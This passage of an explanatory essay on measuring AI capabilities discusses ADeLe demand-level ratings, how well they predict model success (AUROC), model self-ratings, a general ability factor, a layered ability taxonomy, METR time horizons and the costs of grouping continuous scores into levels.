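The last two scales, volume and atypicality, cover features that make an item harder without requiring more ability or knowledge. Volume is higher for ten simple additions than for one. Atypicality is low when an item resembles common material that a model may have memorized. A separate rating from 0 to 100 records how hard the answer is to guess.

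Because every item gets a rating on every scale, labellers don't have to decide which kind of thinking matters most, as they do with Bloom's levels. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a well-known puzzle in which Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the solver has to say where Sally will look. The puzzle might be level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

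The levels should also mean the same thing on every scale. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10 can solve a level 2 item, one in 100 a level 3 item and one in 1,000 a level 4 item. Here the comparison with people sets the difficulty of the item, whereas Levels of AGI uses percentiles to rank the system.

Zhou and colleagues haven't checked these proportions on samples of people, and the marble puzzle doesn't fit them. Its level implies that only one person in 1,000 gets it right, but most children can solve it by about the age of five. The researchers also intend level 4 to be twice as demanding as level 2, which would make the scales more than ordinal, but they haven't shown that it is. The predictions don't depend on this, because the prediction program uses only the order of the levels on each scale.

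### Do people and GPT-4o give the same ratings?

GPT-4o produced all 289,944 ratings. For each scale, it received a description of the ability and of each level, with three example items per level. To check these ratings, five of the researchers rated a sample of 900 items, with three people rating each item. They discussed any item on which their ratings differed by two or more levels, and otherwise took the majority rating.

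They measured agreement with an index called r_WG:

r_WG = 1 − (variance of the ratings ÷ variance expected from random ratings)

Agreement among the human raters averaged 0.83 before they discussed their ratings. Agreement between GPT-4o and the ratings they settled on averaged 0.86, and ranged from 0.75 to 0.94 across the scales. Researchers usually consider anything above 0.7 good.

However, the index can be high even when ratings don't match. Random ratings over six levels have a variance of about 2.9. If one labeller says 3 and the other says 4, the variance is 0.5, so r_WG is 1 − 0.5/2.9, or 0.83. Two labellers could therefore differ by one level on every item and still score nearly as well as GPT-4o did. As with the Bloom labels, the figure suggests that large errors are unlikely but doesn't show how often the ratings match exactly. The human labellers were also authors of the study,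 and outsiders who know the rubrics less well might agree less.

When DeepSeek-V3 replaced GPT-4o as the labeller, its ratings matched the human ratings about as well and led to similarly good predictions. Ratings from the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B matched less well (0.74) and led to moderately worse predictions. These results are what one would expect if the ratings carry real information and small errors do limited damage.

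### One item, from rating to prediction

One of the 16,108 items is a question about a 58-year-old man. Zhou and colleagues publish its ratings, which include these:

| Scale | Demand level |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of applied sciences | 5 |
| Knowledge of natural sciences | 4 |
| Verbal comprehension | 3 |
| Logical reasoning | 3 |
| Atypicality | 3 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 2 |
| Volume | 2 |
| Spatial reasoning | 0 |
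| Understanding other minds | 0 |

To estimate a model's abilities, Zhou and colleagues then plot its success rate at each demand level on each scale. An item counts toward a scale only if none of its other demands is higher, since otherwise a failure could easily have another cause. The question about the 58-year-old counts toward applied sciences, at level 5, but not toward natural sciences, where its demand is lower.

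They then fit an S-shaped curve to the success rates and define the model's ability as the demand level at which the curve passes 50%. For Llama-3.1-405B, the curve for natural sciences is based on about 3,800 items and gives an ability of 4.3. The model should therefore solve somewhat more than half of the level 4 items, which is much less than "has reached level 4" would normally suggest.

Unlike an average score, an ability estimated this way doesn't depend on the test's mix of easy and hard items. Llama-3.1-405B solved 62% of the items used for its natural-science curve. If the test contained 500 copies of every level 5 item, the model's average would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3.

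Comparing an item's demands with a model's abilities gives a rough forecast of whether the model will succeed. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), an earlier version of the work, gives the example of a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 and an item with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because its second ability is too low, even though its other three abilities exceed the demands. For the question about the 58-year-old, Llama's ability of 4.3 in natural sciences is just above the demand of 4. If its ability in applied sciences were also 4.3, it would be below the demand of 5, and Llama would be more likely to fail than succeed.

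For exact forecasts, Zhou and colleagues train a separate random forest for each model. This program combines the results of many decision trees. It uses an item's 19 ratings to estimate the model's chance of success, based on how often the model succeeded on items with similar ratings among thousands of others. For the question about the 58-year-old, it might estimate a 40% chance before the model has attempted the question.

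### How good are the predictions?

Useful forecasts have to separate the items a model will solve from those it won't. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that the forecasting program gave a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen item the model solved than to one it failed. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect forecasts score 1. The predicted percentages should also match how often the model succeeds. If the program says 70% for each of a hundred items, the model should solve about 70 of them. The calibration error is the typical gap between the predicted and actual success rates.

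| What the program hadn't seen before | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| the items | 0.84 | 1 point |
| the whole task | 0.81 | 2 points |
| the whole benchmark | 0.75 | 4 points |

A plain average gives every item the same forecast, so its AUROC is 0.5. By that comparison, demand levels clearly provide information that an average doesn't.

Zhou and colleagues also compared predictions based on demand levels with two stronger baselines. The first was a Llama model trained to predict success from the text of each question. It did about as well as demand levels on new items from familiar tasks and slightly worse on new tasks, where it scored 0.79. The second used numerical summaries of the words in the question and scored 0.74 on new tasks. Both baselines got much worse on new benchmarks. Training the Llama model took around 300 hours on a graphics processor, while the program that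 used demand levels needed about four seconds on a laptop chip once the ratings existed.

An AUROC of 0.75 means that when the program compares one success with one failure, it ranks them in the wrong order one time in four. That is good enough to help choose which of several models should get a question, but a doctor who needs to know whether a particular answer is right would want a much higher score.

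Zhou and colleagues had the same items rated on Bloom's taxonomy and report that those ratings predicted success less well than the demand levels did. This is the most direct evidence on how well Bloom's levels predict AI systems' success. One level out of six can hardly carry as much information as 19 separate demand ratings, so the result doesn't show that Bloom's levels predict nothing.

When Zhou and colleagues used only six of the 19 ratings, AUROC fell by just 0.01 to 0.03 on average. The six included logical reasoning, knowledge of the formal sciences, telling what one knows from what one doesn't, and how hard the answer is to guess, which isn't an ability. Guessability, volume and atypicality alone predicted fairly well. Part of the success comes from recognizing multiple-choice questions, long questions and questions a model may have seen, so good predictions don't prove that the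 scales measure 18 distinct abilities.

### Why benchmarks with the same name disagree

Demand levels can also explain results that look contradictory. DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, a fairly small reasoning model, got these scores on four benchmarks that all claim to test reasoning:

| Benchmark | Score | What the items demand |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90.5% | little: typically 2 for quantitative and 1 for logical reasoning |
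| OlymMATH Easy | 61.8% | more reasoning than GSM8K |
| GPQA | 59.1% | less reasoning than OlymMATH Easy, but a lot of scientific knowledge |
| OlymMATH Hard | 13.3% | around 4, sometimes 5, for several kinds of reasoning |

The model's abilities in quantitative and logical reasoning are 4.5 and 4.3, far above what GSM8K requires and close to what OlymMATH Hard requires, so its scores on the two benchmarks don't conflict. Its reasoning ability could drop a good deal before its GSM8K score fell. On GPQA, by contrast, a model can do badly because it lacks knowledge.

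Zhou and colleagues tested whether each of ADeLe's 20 benchmarks measures what its makers say it does. To pass, a benchmark needed a wide spread of demand levels on the claimed abilities and low demands on everything else. No benchmark met both conditions. MedCalcBench, for example, is meant to test medical calculation, but its items vary more in how much text a solver has to search through. The cutoffs are a matter of judgement, and stricter or looser ones would change some of the results. Even so, the main finding is a problem for anyone who builds a graded scale from existing benchmarks.

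### Where the evidence stops

Even the new benchmarks in this study are written tests with definite answers. Zhou and colleagues left out tasks with long answers or several valid ones, and removed items that their automatic graders couldn't mark reliably. The tests don't involve images, robots or jobs that take an agent several days. Most employers care about success at work such as running a project or advising a client, and whether demand levels predict that is an open question.

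The models are also old, with GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1 among the strongest. ADeLe has few good items at level 5 or above, and the best models still solved a fair share of them, so the data didn't reach the level where their success falls to 50%. To complete the curves, Zhou and colleagues added an imaginary level 20 at which every model fails, and gave it half of the total weight. Ability scores above 5 therefore depend heavily on this assumption. Placing today's systems on the scale would require harder items.

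Researchers can use the rubrics to rate new questions, so the rubrics can remain useful for longer than the original items. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, for example, reuses them in a 2026 study of AI systems' propensities, or what they tend to do and not only what they can do. It describes a demand profile as what a fully competent solver would need to answer correctly. Bloom labels depend on a similar imagined solver. Atypicality serves as a warning that a real model may be remembering the answer.

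### Can a model rate its own chances?

Researchers can have the model rate its own attempt instead of rating the item themselves. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) did this with 12 models and 38 tasks in *Beyond Confidence*. After answering, each model gave ratings from 1 to 10 for confidence, effort, understanding, ability, pleasantness, self-esteem and relevance to its goals. Bhattacharyya and colleagues treat the ratings only as signals and take no position on whether a model can observe itself.

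Ratings of effort and ability usually predicted failure better than confidence, which tended to be too high. Using the best single rating for each model raised AUROC by about 7 to 10 points over confidence alone. This somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because a user wouldn't know in advance which rating would work best. The feelings-related ratings added very little.

The seven ratings don't include a Bloom level, but the results support a distinction that Bloom's taxonomy also draws, between recall and reasoning. Effort was the better predictor on tasks that need a lot of reasoning, while ability and confidence were better on tasks that mostly need recall. Subject area showed no such pattern. Knowing whether an item calls for recall or reasoning can therefore help someone choose which warning sign to check, though this is a much more modest use than ranking the two.

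Bhattacharyya and colleagues also tried combining the ratings. A simple average of all seven predicted failure worse than confidence alone, by 0.07 to 0.12 of AUROC. Programs that learned how much weight to give each rating outperformed confidence alone by 0.03 to 0.17, which suggests the ratings contained useful information that the simple average lost.

### Is there one general factor?

A single scale would be easier to defend if all abilities rose and fell together. People's abilities partly do, and psychologists call the common factor g. It typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the differences in people's scores on cognitive tests.

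Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for a similar factor in AI systems. He used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. For 19 models with scores on the same five benchmarks, this sum captured 90% of the variation. On that evidence, a single number would rank these models very well.

But the models came out over several years, and later ones are better at almost everything. In a group of children aged 5 to 15, height and vocabulary go together closely because both increase with age, yet tall ten-year-olds don't know many more words than short ones. Krakauer recognizes this problem and also analysed models from each period separately, using four benchmarks:

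| Period | Models | Share of differences that one factor captures |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

He suggests that the factor weakened when reasoning models arrived, because they improved most at problems that need a long search for a solution and less at those that need broad knowledge. This is plausible, but he rightly calls the results provisional. With only four models, one factor must account for at least a third of the differences whatever the scores are, and with three models at least half.

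The fall could also have happened because the best models were close to full marks on some of these benchmarks by late 2024. When every model scores between 94% and 96%, the differences are mostly noise, and noise on one test isn't correlated with noise on another. The single factor would then explain less of the variation in scores even if the models hadn't become more specialized.

The number of factors also depends on which models researchers include. A 2023 analysis found three factors, and a later one found only one. Zhou and colleagues think the likely reason is that the analyses used different samples of models. Their method avoids this dependence by estimating each model's abilities from that model's results alone.

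Even a strong general factor wouldn't justify ranking tasks by level. A model that beats another at coding would probably beat it at mathematics too, but this wouldn't show which coding problems either model can solve, or that mathematics belongs at a higher level than coding. A single score is probably enough to choose between a model from 2023 and one from 2025. The evidence favours using several scores to choose between two models from the same month, or to predict which items one of them will fail.

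### Structure without a single order

Several numbers don't have to be an unstructured list. Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026), in *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, arrange 14 abilities in three layers:

| Layer | Abilities |
|---|---|
| Primitive | perception, attention, memory |
| Constructed | understanding meaning, using language in context, reasoning, emotion, understanding other minds |
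| Integrative | metacognition, social interaction, planning and decisions, creativity, cultural competence, moral reasoning |

The layers reflect which abilities develop earlier in people and which ones support others. For example, moral reasoning often depends on understanding other minds, because judging an action requires considering what the person intended. Abilities in the same layer, such as creativity and planning, are not ranked against each other. An ability in a lower layer may help with one above it without being enough for it, and some tasks may need the lower ability more than others do.

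Rating an item separately on each ability it requires helps most when a model fails. If the model fails a reasoning problem set in a long document, the cause may be its memory or attention. A developer can test this by shortening the document and keeping the problem the same. If the model then succeeds, its reasoning was probably fine. A single level for the whole item wouldn't point to this test, because it combines the demands of the document's length with those of the reasoning.

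Fang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't independently validated the links between abilities. Their starting point, "ability inversion", also gives a reason to doubt those links. It occurs when a model does well at advanced work but is unreliable at basic operations such as counting. If a model can do the advanced work without the basic ability, that ability may not support the work in models as it does in people. Fang and colleagues could reply that success without the basic ability is fragile and will disappear when the task changes slightly. Researchers could test that prediction by comparing how well models that can and can't count reliably do on altered versions of harder problems.

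One study used its taxonomy of 14 abilities to classify 15,934 research papers on language models. Reasoning was a main subject of 21.3% of the papers, while six of the abilities each appeared in fewer than 2%. Even with a good taxonomy, predictions about those six would be based on little evidence.

### Time as a continuous scale

METR, which examined Anthropic's research data, also publishes a measure of capability that has no levels. This measure, called the time horizon, is the length of task that a system completes with a 50% success rate. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

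METR first times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, that range from very short to many hours long. It then runs the AI system on the same tasks and fits an S-shaped curve to the results, with success on one axis and the logarithm of the human time on the other. The horizon is the time at which the curve passes 50%. A system might have this curve:

| Time a skilled person needs | Chance that the system succeeds |
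|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 90% |
| 1 hour | 75% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 25% |

The model's time horizon is four hours, which means it fails half of four-hour tasks. For an 80% chance of success, tasks can be no longer than about 42 minutes. A four-hour time horizon doesn't mean that the model can be trusted with four-hour tasks or that it can work alone for four hours.

The method closely resembles ADeLe's, but it rates each task by how long it takes a human instead of by 18 demand levels. Using one scale makes the result easy to understand and to track over the years, but four hours of routine data entry and four hours of hunting for an obscure bug get the same forecast. ADeLe would separate them because the data entry has a high volume and the bug hunt needs more reasoning. A horizon measured on software tasks may also poorly predict success on legal or medical work.

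In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so it gives an early version of Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of "at least" 16 hours. ADeLe has the same problem at the top of its scales. To find the point where success falls to 50%, testers need enough tasks that are too long for the system. Beyond the range of the tasks, the estimate depends on the shape of the fitted curve.

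Suppose a system completes 80% of 16-hour tasks, the longest in the test. If its curve is as steep as the one in the table, its horizon is about 92 hours. If the curve is twice as steep, the horizon is about 38 hours. On four-hour tasks, the system would succeed 92% of the time under the first curve and 97% under the second, a difference that a few lucky or unlucky runs could produce. Longer tasks would show which curve is right, but METR would have to pay skilled people to spend days on each one.

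### What cutting a scale into levels loses

Suppose a scale divides time horizons into three levels, with level 1 below one hour, level 2 from one hour to eight, and level 3 above eight hours. If every system's curve is as steep as the one in the table, a system at the bottom of level 2 would complete 25% of four-hour tasks and one at the top would complete 63%. A customer who knows only that a system is at level 2 can't tell where in that range its success rate falls.

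Systems on either side of the boundary can be almost equally useful. Those with horizons of 7.5 and 8.5 hours are at different levels, but they complete about 62% and 65% of four-hour tasks. Levels also make steady progress look sudden. If a developer's systems improve from a one-hour horizon to two hours, then four, then nine, only the last improvement changes their level.

Some decisions need a cutoff, such as whether a company must add safeguards before releasing a model. The company can apply a cutoff to the measured value and still publish the value with its margin of error, so that other people can choose their own cutoffs. A programmer who can check the result in a minute may accept a 50% chance of success, while a bank that processes payments without review would need a far higher one.

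Demand levels also divide a continuous scale into steps, since GPT-4o has to rate each item with a whole number. Zhou and colleagues chose whole numbers because people and models find it hard to apply finer distinctions from a single rubric. But the abilities they calculate from thousands of these ratings can take any value. For example, two models might have abilities of 4.1 and 4.8, and reporting only that both had "reached level 4" would hide this difference.
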